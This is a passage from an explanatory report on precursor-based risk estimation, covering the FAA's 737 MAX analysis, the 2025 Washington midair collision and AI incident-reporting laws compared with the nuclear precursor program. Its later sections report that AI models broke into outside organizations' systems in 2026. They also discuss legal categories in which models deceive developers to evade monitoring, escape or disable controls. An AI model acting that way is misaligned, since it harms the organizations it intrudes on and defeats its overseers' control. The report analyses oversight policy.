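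Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he had chosen such a figure in a different analysis by asking several FAA pilots. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable middle value.

Expected deaths rise in proportion to the share of crews that would fail, so when the uncertainty is this wide, the estimate should use the average share rather than a middle value. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that 1% of crews would fail but thinks there is a 10% chance that half of them would. The average is (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 5.9%, which gives about 12 expected deaths before the fix. That is four times the guideline, so even a fairly confident analyst should have concluded that the risk was too high.

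Other evidence also suggested that 1% was too low. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognize and react to this kind of failure in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but told the House committee that it could find no record of telling the FAA about it.

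One simulator run doesn't establish a failure rate, and pilots who had read the November directive were better prepared than the test pilot. But if 99% of pilots would cope, a professional test pilot's failure in a known test would be surprising.

### Was the estimate wrong or unlucky?

The second crash alone does not prove that the estimated 1.2% chance of a crash was wrong. An agency that makes hundreds of such estimates should expect a few crashes this unlikely even if all the estimates are correct.

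The second crash is still strong evidence against the FAA's assumption that 1% of crews would fail. If half of crews would fail, the chance of a crash in that period was 45%, about 38 times as high as under that assumption. An analyst who was 90% confident in the 1% figure before the second crash should afterward give it only about a 20% chance.

The first crash alone suggested that the FAA's December estimate was too low. The MAX had been in passenger service for 17 months when Lion Air 610 crashed. If the fleet had grown steadily to 240 aircraft by then, the observed rate was one crash in about 170 aircraft-years, 55 times that estimate. One accident is very little data, but even the lowest rate compatible with it at 95% confidence, about one crash per 6,700 aircraft-years, is higher than the FAA's.

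This comparison is somewhat unfair to the FAA, because MCAS was examined only after an accident, and a rate calculated right after an aircraft's first crash will usually be too high. The FAA had also issued its directive, which should have helped. But the draft handbook now advises engineers to assume that a problem will keep causing accidents at the rate already observed, unless circumstances indicate otherwise. In December 2018 the main circumstance was the directive, and the FAA had no measurement of how much it helped.

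Together, the two crashes and the simulator test make it much more likely that the estimate was wrong than that the FAA was unlucky, but they do not show which input was wrong. False sensor readings could have been more common than the FAA assumed, though the crew figure had the weakest support.

### The estimate after the second crash

On 12 March 2019, two days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, an FAA engineer drafted a new analysis. According to the Reuters report *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, the engineer estimated that the fleet's risk was more than 13 times the guideline, and an FAA official noted that the analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days.

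At the December rate, 387 aircraft would have had a 0.7% chance over the same 60 days. If the crews accounted for the whole difference, the new figure would mean that about 40% of them would fail to recover.

The Independent reports that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding the aircraft, but that officials wanted to examine the raw data from the two crashes first. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March (*Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, FAA, 2022).

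Accounts of the draft's role differ. In 2019 the FAA told FlightGlobal that an analysis completed on 12 March had supported the grounding. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the engineer's document was never completed and never went through management review, because detailed flight data were lacking.

### Criticism and replies

The House committee's majority staff accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with the public's safety. They thought the 1 in 100 assumption grossly overestimated pilots' abilities, and objected that the FAA would not say which senior officials had known about the analysis. Bahrami told them he was unfamiliar with the details but believed that FAA staff had used the process properly.

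FAA Administrator Steve Dickson, who took office after both crashes, testified in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident at the time. In later written answers, he said the FAA had known after the accident about the faulty sensor and MCAS's response. Boeing said its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's, but this is little extra evidence if both analyses used the same assumption about crews.

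Congress also ordered an outside review, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), which found that the FAA's guidance did not explain how uncertainty in a result should affect the decision. The reviewers made 13 recommendations, including measuring how flight crews perform in a wide range of conditions and having outsiders check important analyses. They suggested the NRC's risk assessments as a model, although those also depend on judgments about whether plant crews will repair equipment in time. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the reviewers, who found only one recognized expert in the method at the agency.

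In 2023 the inspector general similarly found that the FAA had followed its process but lacked data on how pilots react in abnormal situations and had not updated its guidance in over a decade, according to a summary by HSToday. The FAA accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations.

Measuring pilots' reactions is hard because the manufacturer has a large stake in the result. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The FAA approved the redesigned aircraft in November 2020.

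### Changes to the method

The FAA published a revised handbook for public comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The draft keeps the formula and the interim guideline of 3 deaths. When engineers rely on judgment, it recommends that they repeat the calculation with high and low values, particularly for human reliability and for results above two-thirds of the guideline. The apparent MAX figure of 2.01 is just above two-thirds of the guideline, and raising the crew failure share to 2% would have put it over the guideline itself.

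Under the same draft, engineers should not set every uncertain input to its worst value at once, because this would distract managers from the outcomes they should expect. That is reasonable when several inputs are uncertain, but for the MAX, changing the crew assumption alone was enough to reverse the decision.

The inspector general examined the review board again in an audit released on 21 April 2026, after bird strikes on two MAX aircraft in 2023 led to smoke on board. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) reports that the board had not fully resolved several concerns raised by accident investigators. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* adds that the FAA agreed with the recommendations but defended the board's process as effective. Boeing had not yet delivered a permanent software fix, and the inspector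 general urged the FAA to make sure pilots were notified and trained.

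## The close encounters before the 2025 Washington collision

Before the 2025 collision, FAA systems recorded thousands of close encounters between airliners and helicopters around Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. Nobody used these records to estimate the risk of a collision, although the FAA had estimated the risk of another 737 MAX crash.

On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter half a mile from the airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, completed its final report a year later.

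According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, to make room for departures. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor radio reception cut out the word "circling", a clue that the jet was changing runways. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of another aircraft by watching it. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching in the dark, and the instructor had probably picked out the wrong one.

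Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch at that moment and blocked most of the message.

### A gap of 75 feet

The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the east bank of the Potomac River and had a height limit of 200 feet. Airplanes on the standard descent path to runway 33 crossed the same bank at about 275 feet, roughly 75 feet above a helicopter flying at that limit.

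Even that gap depended on the helicopter staying close to the bank, but the route had no side boundaries. The descent path drops about 5 feet for every 100 feet flown, so the gap would disappear about 1,400 feet out over the river. The aircraft's own height reduces the gap further.

Helicopter altimeters were not accurate enough for such a small vertical gap between aircraft. The NTSB found that the Black Hawk's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, although every part of the system was within its permitted error. The crew probably thought they were below the 200-foot limit, but the collision happened at about 278 feet. In the 13 months before the accident, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route exceeded the limit at least once.

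FAA officials testified that they had not designed the routes to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. Many Army pilots believed the routes did keep them apart, and nothing on the chart showed otherwise. Controllers often made helicopters wait while an airplane landed on runway 33, but no written procedure required this. One Army pilot had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 fewer than ten times. Controllers had told him to wait every time, so his experience gave him little reason to worry.

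### What the encounter counts measure

After the accident, an FAA data-sharing program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) counted encounters between helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport. The count covers October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings:

| Sideways distance | Vertical distance | Encounters | Per year | Per 100,000 takeoffs and landings |
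|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 4,681 | 1,611 |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 65 | 22 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 26 | 9 |

The last figure is 0.009%. The NTSB's table gives 0.004%, which does not match its own counts.

The 15,214 encounters include both the 210 and the 85, and some may belong to both groups. At least 125 of the 210 had a vertical gap of 200 feet or more, since any with a smaller gap would also be among the 85.

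Calling all 15,214 encounters near misses, as TravelPulse's *US Lawmakers Grill FAA Over 15,000 Near-Misses Before Fatal DC Crash* does, is misleading, because a helicopter crew with an airplane in sight could legally and safely pass within a mile of it. The counts do not show which crews were using visual separation or whether those crews had identified the right airplane.

A separate FAA analysis of radar data found 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4. The NTSB says the data cover January 2018 to February 2025, or 86 months, but its monthly averages imply only 62 months of data. If the data cover 62 months, aircraft came within 500 feet of each other about 67 times a year. CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* reports 99 such encounters in 2024.

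### Who had the data

Several organizations had part of the evidence:

| Data | Who had access | What it contained | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks | FAA | 348 encounters within 500 feet | The FAA used them mainly to study efficiency |
| Automated risk alerts | FAA | 874 alerts from June 2022 to May 2025 | Reviewers classed none as a near midair collision |
| Airliners' collision-avoidance equipment | Airlines and ASIAS | 78 instructions to avoid a helicopter, 2021–2024 | No instructions at the lowest heights |
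| Pilots' reports to airlines | Airlines and ASIAS | 85 close calls from February 2020 to October 2024 | Voluntary |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | None near the airport | Pilots rarely filed them |

The 85 pilot reports and the 85 very close encounters are separate counts that match by coincidence. Each year, pilots filed about 18 such reports, while radar showed about 67 encounters within 500 feet. Even if every report concerned one of these encounters, pilots would have reported only about a quarter of them this way.

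The collision-avoidance data had a more serious gap. The equipment does not issue instructions to climb or descend when a descending airplane is below 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms. ASIAS analysts had used these instructions to identify some risk farther from the airport, but the method could not detect conflicts where Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. Crews also had the least protection in those conflicts. In the NTSB's simulations of the accident, a newer system that gave instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90%.

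### Warnings from controllers and pilots

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group that year and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway. Members did not recall a formal reply, although one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security.

In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the 2025 collision later occurred. The FAA's charting office rejected the idea because it used that term only for places on the ground.

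Good Morning America quotes an airline captain who reported a near midair collision with a helicopter in April 2024 and asked for better separation. Controllers had not warned the crew about the helicopter. A former safety specialist at the tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports of aircraft getting too close because such reports made the tower look bad. She said she had faced retaliation for raising concerns.

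FAA rules required a yearly review of the helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce records of any reviews. According to TravelPulse, Senator Maria Cantwell argued that the FAA was responsible for acting if the data raised questions about the routes.

### Why nobody estimated the risk

The FAA had no standard definition of "too close" and therefore no agreed event to count. Its staff did not routinely add up the encounters in the radar data. PSA could not see the FAA's radar-based counts, and the Army neither took part in ASIAS nor monitored its own helicopters' flight data for safety.

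The FAA staff who reviewed individual alerts mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Visual separation made very close passes legal, so an encounter could be dangerous and still pass the review. FAA official Nick Fuller told the NTSB's hearing that "most of the operations that we looked into were actually compliant", according to CBS News.

The NRC's precursor program scores events whether or not anyone was at fault, as it did with the 2020 storm at Duane Arnold. A similar program for air traffic would have estimated how likely each encounter was to become a collision.

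### A calculation the FAA could have made

The simplest estimate multiplies the yearly number of very close encounters by the chance that one becomes a collision. The NTSB's analysis of the encounter data gives no such probability, so the values in the first column below are assumptions:

| Assumed chance of collision per very close encounter | Collisions per year | Average wait | Chance of a collision within ten years |
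|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.26 | 4 years | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.026 | 38 years | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0026 | 380 years | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00026 | 3,800 years | 0.3% |

The range is wide, and the lack of collisions before 2025 does little to narrow it. By the 3/n rule, 85 encounters without a collision show only that the chance of a collision per encounter is below about 1 in 28.

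The FAA could also have asked how small the chance of a close encounter ending in a collision would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If it had applied the aircraft design limit for catastrophic accidents, 1 in a billion, to each takeoff or landing, the roughly 290,000 takeoffs and landings a year would allow one collision every 3,400 years. With 26 very close encounters a year, no more than about 1 in 90,000 could end in a collision. Even a limit of 1 in 10 million per takeoff or landing would require that chance to be below about 1 in 900.

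Defending the route would therefore have required good evidence that crews almost always saw and avoided each other. Analysts could have checked this by comparing radio recordings with radar tracks to see how often pilots reported an airplane in sight but then flew toward it.

### Counting at smaller distances

The radar data can also help narrow the range. Encounters within 1,000 feet were about 12 times as common as encounters within 500 feet. If aircraft passed each other at random, they would be only 4 times as common, because a circle with twice the radius has four times the area. The larger ratio suggests that the routes, controllers and pilots were keeping many aircraft apart.

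The table extrapolates the count of close encounters to smaller distances under two assumptions. A further assumption is that aircraft collide if their centers come within about 60 feet, which is a rough threshold because aircraft are wider than they are tall.

| Distance | Encounters per year if the steep drop continues | Encounters per year if the rest pass at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 787 (recorded) | 787 (recorded) |
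| 500 feet | 67 (recorded) | 67 (recorded) |
| 250 feet | 5.8 | 17 |
| 125 feet | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| About 60 feet | 0.04 | 1.1 |

The first assumption gives a collision about every 24 years, and the second gives about one a year. The second is hard to reconcile with the record, because at that rate the chance of five years without a collision would be less than 1%.

The truth could lie between the two. A crew watching the wrong airplane will not steer away from the one it might hit, so the steep drop may stop at short distances. If the drop stopped at 250 feet, a collision would occur about every three years.

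An analyst could have tested this by counting encounters within 250 feet. The count over 62 months would be about 30 if the steep drop continued and 87 if it stopped at 500 feet, a difference too large to explain by chance. Counts at 125 feet would be less reliable because an altimeter error of 100 feet would be nearly as large as the distance being measured. Extrapolating from these counts to a collision would still depend on an assumption about the shape of the curve, as with height errors over the Atlantic.

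These figures cover all encounters on Routes 1 and 4, not only those near runway 33. They are too rough to give a reliable collision rate, but they would have justified a closer look at the route.

### Did the airport stand out?

The warning in these numbers is easier to see after the collision. A rate based on this airport's record alone will probably be too high, as with the 737 MAX after its first crash.

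As an invented example, suppose that nine other airports had each had 85 equally close encounters and no collisions. Washington's record alone gives an estimate of one collision in about 85 encounters, or one every three years at its encounter rate. Pooling all ten airports would give one in about 850, or one every 33 years at Washington.

Some comparisons made Washington look ordinary, but they are weak evidence. From February 2020 to February 2025, airliners' collision-avoidance equipment gave 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights there, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. This measure includes conflicts with all kinds of aircraft and leaves out conflicts at the lowest heights. In the FAA's database of near midair collisions, only 30 of the 8,781 reports from 1987 to March 2021 came from near the airport. Michigan Public (2025) notes that pilots file these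 reports themselves, based on their own judgment of the danger.

A better comparison would count helicopter encounters at the same distances at every airport. After the accident, the FAA used radar and other data to study helicopter routes at US airports, but it left out Washington. It found places where it thought changes were necessary. FAA officials told CBS News that close encounters with helicopters at Las Vegas fell by 30% in the three weeks after the agency acted.

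Other places also had worrying close encounters, but no disaster like the Washington collision, which The Air Current calls the first major US commercial air disaster in 16 years. Without comparable counts of these encounters, it is impossible to tell whether Washington was unusually dangerous or just unlucky.

Encounter counts alone might not have drawn attention to runway 33, because the FAA's map shows concentrations north and south of the airport as well as at the accident site. The evidence least affected by hindsight is the controllers' proposals to move the route and mark the danger on the chart, and the 75-foot gap, which anyone could have calculated from the route's height limit and the descent path.

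### Reforms after the collision

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport two days after the accident. In March 2025 the NTSB called the gap insufficient and issued urgent recommendations, and three days later the FAA removed that section of Route 4 from its charts. The FAA made the helicopter restrictions permanent in January 2026, with exceptions for essential flights.

The NTSB's final report made 33 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army. Three of them would make precursor data more useful:

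- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of encounters and their locations.
- The FAA should promptly tell the operators involved in near midair collisions and collision-avoidance alerts. The helicopter operators around Washington had mostly been unaware of the alerts that their aircraft caused.
- The Army should monitor flight data from its helicopters in US airspace. Defense Department policy already required such a program, but an Army official testified that it had no funding.

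The database would let analysts compare airports before an accident. To estimate the risk, they would also need the amount of traffic at each airport and some record of whether the crews had seen each other.

The FAA said in May 2026 that it had addressed several of the recommendations and planned to address several more by the end of the year. It was still considering the others, some of which would require new regulations. Its statement did not mention the database. The agency had also begun using AI tools to look for other hotspots. In January 2026, it permanently lowered the traffic pattern at Van Nuys Airport in California by 200 feet to reduce conflicts with airplanes landing at nearby Burbank.

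In 2025 the Army changed its reporting system so that every report goes to the unit's safety officer, who must respond. Congress questioned officials about the encounter data, and in February 2026 the NTSB testified about its final report (NTSB, 2026).

The FAA has also suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes near busy airports nationwide. Controllers must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart. Passing closer than that now breaks a rule even if the pilots can see each other, which removes the main reason reviewers could dismiss close encounters as compliant.

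## What AI incident reporting collects, set against the nuclear program

The FAA had records of the close encounters around Washington before the 2025 collision, but nobody used them to estimate the risk. A regulator would probably never receive the equivalent records for AI systems. Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents, but most of the duties apply only after someone has been harmed, so the laws leave out most of the events that a precursor program needs.

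### Who must report what

One of the European Union's two separate reporting duties comes from *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The article is due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

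Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers report to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines by type of incident. Developers who sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

California's law, SB 53, applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

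- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only kind of incident that can occur without harm, and it does not count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

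New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same four categories (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It gives developers much less time to report than California does (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026).

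| Duty | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Events without harm | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for major disruption of infrastructure | No | No incident reports |
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | Some security breaches | No incident reports |
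| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Some deception by models | Yearly anonymized summary for the legislature and governor, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Some deception by models | Yearly anonymized summary for the governor and legislative leaders, from 2028 |

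If US reactor operators had to report only events that killed or injured someone, the NRC would have learned of few, if any, of its 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Operators would not have had to report the storm at Duane Arnold or the hole at Davis-Besse.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California said the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

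### Incidents collected from the news

Two public databases use wider definitions. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors have built since 2020, accepts events that caused harm or nearly did. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also includes "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. These hazards are similar to precursors.

Both databases draw largely on news reports, so an event usually has to become public and interest a journalist before it appears. A chatbot that insults a customer may be in the news within hours, but the public may never hear about a model that bypasses a company's internal controls. As with pilots' voluntary reports, the count can rise because there are more incidents, because AI is used more, or because incidents get more attention. The databases are useful for finding examples of what can go wrong, but they can't be used to calculate incident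 rates.

The OECD has also drawn up a common framework for reporting incidents, and the European Commission has tried to align its approach with that framework. If companies all used the same framework for their own reports, analysts could at least combine incidents from different countries.

### What a precursor program needs

Sattison, who worked on the NRC's program at the national laboratory in Idaho, set out what any industry would need to run one. Sattison lists six conditions:

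- A recognized authority owns the program and gives it consistent goals.
- Companies have reasons to report honestly, and analysts can ask them for more detail.
- Analysts can tell a real change in safety from a change in the program.
- The selection criteria catch precursors without too many false alarms, and they stay the same over time.
- Risk models are mature enough that people trust them to include the main paths to an accident.
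- A consistent team analyzes events continually.

The NRC has only partly met these conditions, but they are still a useful test of whether AI incident reports could support a probability estimate.

### No single owner

The NRC regulates every US power reactor and runs the precursor program. AI has no equivalent authority. In Europe, an incident report may go to the AI Office or to a national authority. In the United States, California and New York each have their own office, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers a third law, in Illinois.

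California's and New York's offices can each let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's own, which leaves room for a single national system. Until there is such a rule, the states could pool the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help analysts spot the same failure at several companies, but it would not capture events that the laws don't require developers to report.

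### Can anyone tell if a report is missing?

Sattison describes compliance with the nuclear reporting rules as "virtually absolute". The NRC has inspectors permanently based at every plant, so it can readily detect a failure to report, and the penalties are severe. Inspectors can overlook things, as they did at Davis-Besse, but they make it hard for a company to conceal an event it has recognized.

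No AI law described here puts inspectors inside a company. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated team to enforce the state's RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Its lawyers can punish a company for hiding an incident only after someone discovers it.

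A nuclear licensee event report has a standard format with very detailed guidelines, and the NRC questions the operator about anything unclear. California and New York require only four things in an AI incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies for reporting, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

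That is too little information to score an event. At Duane Arnold, the analyst knew how far the cooling flow had dropped, when each power line had failed and which pumps were still available. An analyst scoring an AI incident would need to know what the model could reach, which controls it got past, which ones remained, how long the problem lasted and who noticed it. The state offices could ask for more, but the laws do not guarantee it.

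The EU's draft form for high-risk AI systems is more promising. It has five sections and should give authorities across the EU consistent, comparable data, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). AI CERTs, a training company, says the Commission modeled the form on existing European reports for cyberattacks and medical devices. But the form applies to serious incidents, so it would produce good descriptions of accidents and few of near misses.

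California exempts its AI incident reports from public records requests, and even the copies that go to legislators may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). Sattison names proprietary information and fear of repercussions as barriers to honest disclosure, so some confidentiality may lead to better reports. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the analysis. The NRC published the first reactor scores event by event, which allowed INPO to challenge them and show that some were probably far too high. Outsiders could not check the analysis of individual events from a yearly summary of anonymous totals.

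### Changing rules and an untested risk model

Report counts from different years are comparable only if the reporting criteria stay the same. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This is sensible, because a smaller model may become as dangerous as today's largest ones. But if a new threshold doubled the number of companies covered, the number of reports might double without any change in safety. The state could publish totals under both the old and new definitions. It would also need to allow for companies getting better at reporting in the first few years.

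The lack of a shared risk model is a more serious problem. The NRC's program began with the event trees of WASH-1400 and one well-defined accident, core damage, whose probability it had to estimate. SB 53 covers events as different as a biological attack, a cyberattack by a model without human supervision, and a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess these risks, but each sets its own thresholds. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behavior.

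A program can start with an immature risk model. The first reactor analysts used only a few standard event trees. Sattison also points out that a noteworthy event that fits no path in the risk model is a sign that the model is inadequate, so early AI reports could improve the models if they described events in enough detail. But the reactor program took years to develop credible scores, even though reactors of the same type work in much the same way from year to year.

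Analysts for AI incidents are also only now being hired. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The NRC and its contractor already have teams that analyze nuclear incidents.

### What is the AI equivalent of a reactor-year?

Estimating a rate also requires a measure of exposure. This is easy for reactors because their number and periods of operation are known. None of the four items that California and New York require in an incident report covers how much a model was used. New York will have a register of large frontier developers from January 2027, but a list of companies does not show how much their models are used.

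The obvious candidates are queries, deployments (each release of a model for use) and agent-hours, the time that models spend carrying out tasks on their own. The choice can determine whether the risk appears to be rising or falling. Suppose that reported near misses triple from 10 to 30 in a year in which use also grows:

| Measure of exposure | First year | Second year | Near misses per unit of exposure |
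|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100 billion | 600 billion | Fall by half |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 100 million | Fall by 70% |
| Deployments | 20 | 30 | Double |

These figures are invented, but a company could choose whichever measure made its record look best. Each measure can also count very different amounts of use as equal. One query may ask for a recipe and another may start a week of programming. A faster model does more in an agent-hour, and a deployment may reach a thousand people or a billion.

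The reactor analysts measured power losses per reactor-year and failures of backup equipment per use. AI analysts could likewise choose a measure for each path to an accident. For models that break out of a test environment, the natural measure of exposure is the number of hours of testing in which a model had some possible route to the internet. For users seeking help with a weapon, it is the number of such requests, including those the model refused. Companies probably have the logs to count both, so the main obstacle is that nobody requires them to.

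Even with a good measure, old and new models would not be comparable. If a model works for 1 million agent-hours without a serious incident, the upper limit under the 3/n rule is 3 incidents per million hours. At that rate, a successor that worked for 100 million hours could have up to 300. The successor may also have new capabilities, in which case the first model's record would be of little use for estimating its incident rate. Reactors change too, but too slowly for analysts to need a new estimate every few months.

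### Proposals to collect near misses

Kris Shrishak's *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023) proposed a voluntary system, modeled on aviation's, in which developers and users of AI could report confidentially and without punishment. Shrishak argued that databases built from media reports come too late to prevent the incidents they record. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, recommended combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

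Legislators have proposed mandatory versions. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone was hurt. There were four kinds:

- a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested
- the theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
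- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model

The draft would have given developers 72 hours to report such an event. It also required a yearly independent audit of each large developer, which might have revealed unreported events. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar definition.

The New York draft would have collected precursors, but it left companies to judge whether an event was evidence of increased risk. The nuclear rules depend less on such judgments, because operators report specified events and the NRC decides afterward how dangerous they were. An AI law could also list events that are easy to recognize, such as a model reaching a network it was supposed to be cut off from, or a monitoring system not running while a model worked.

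OpenAI made its own proposal in August 2026. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. These would include conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Because the conduct only has to be capable of this, some near misses would count. But the definition focuses on harm to outsiders, so it might leave out incidents in which a model disabled only its developer's own controls.

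### Should AI rules wait for this evidence?

Supporters of incident reporting see it as a way to base AI laws on evidence rather than guesses. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly supports disclosure as a foundation for future policy, and the Reason Foundation welcomes rules based on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

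The reactor program gives this argument some support. Evidence from operations lowered some estimates, such as the probability that auxiliary feedwater would fail, and raised others, such as the probability that the sump at Davis-Besse would clog. Companies that think regulators exaggerate the risk therefore also have a reason to want good records.

Critics reply that companies will report selectively, and the incentives to report fully are weak. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation and that the consequences of an incident report are unclear. A company that reports faithfully may also look more dangerous than one that does not.

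Reports from other people can partly correct for this. SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns and lets members of the public report incidents. Suppose that developers report 40 events in a year, other people report 20, and 10 events are on both lists. The developers reported half of the events that others knew about, so their 40 are probably about half of the total, which would be

40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80.

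The method assumes that the two groups notice events independently. Conspicuous events are more likely to be on both lists, so the true total would probably be higher than 80. The method also fails for events that only the developer could have seen, and there is no good substitute for inspections or audits in those cases.

The objection that the definitions depend on harm is correct for the current laws. If a rule requires a demonstrated risk but counts mainly deaths and injuries as evidence of one, the first important evidence may come from a disaster. Supporters can answer that legislators can fix the definitions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and want California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. But California's yearly review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not the definition of an incident. New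 York's office may recommend changes to any part of its law.

A short record without harm could also be falsely reassuring. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027 and may contain few incidents or none. By the 3/n rule, a year with no reports would rule out only underlying rates above three incidents a year, and even three a year is not comforting for events that kill or injure people. That limit also assumes that companies report every incident. If they report half, the limit rises to six a year, and if they report a tenth, it rises to 30.

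Near misses would make the record informative much sooner. If one near miss in a hundred ended in serious harm, a rate of one harmful incident a year would mean about a hundred near misses a year. Even if companies reported only a tenth of them, the state would receive about ten reports in the first year. But to estimate the probability of harm from those reports, analysts would have to justify the one-in-a-hundred figure, and to do that they would need to know which barriers failed and which held in each case.

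## A trial precursor calculation for the AI intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Some of the companies described which barriers failed and which held, in more detail than California's or New York's reporting law requires. These details are enough to attempt the kind of calculation for AI that the NRC makes for reactors.

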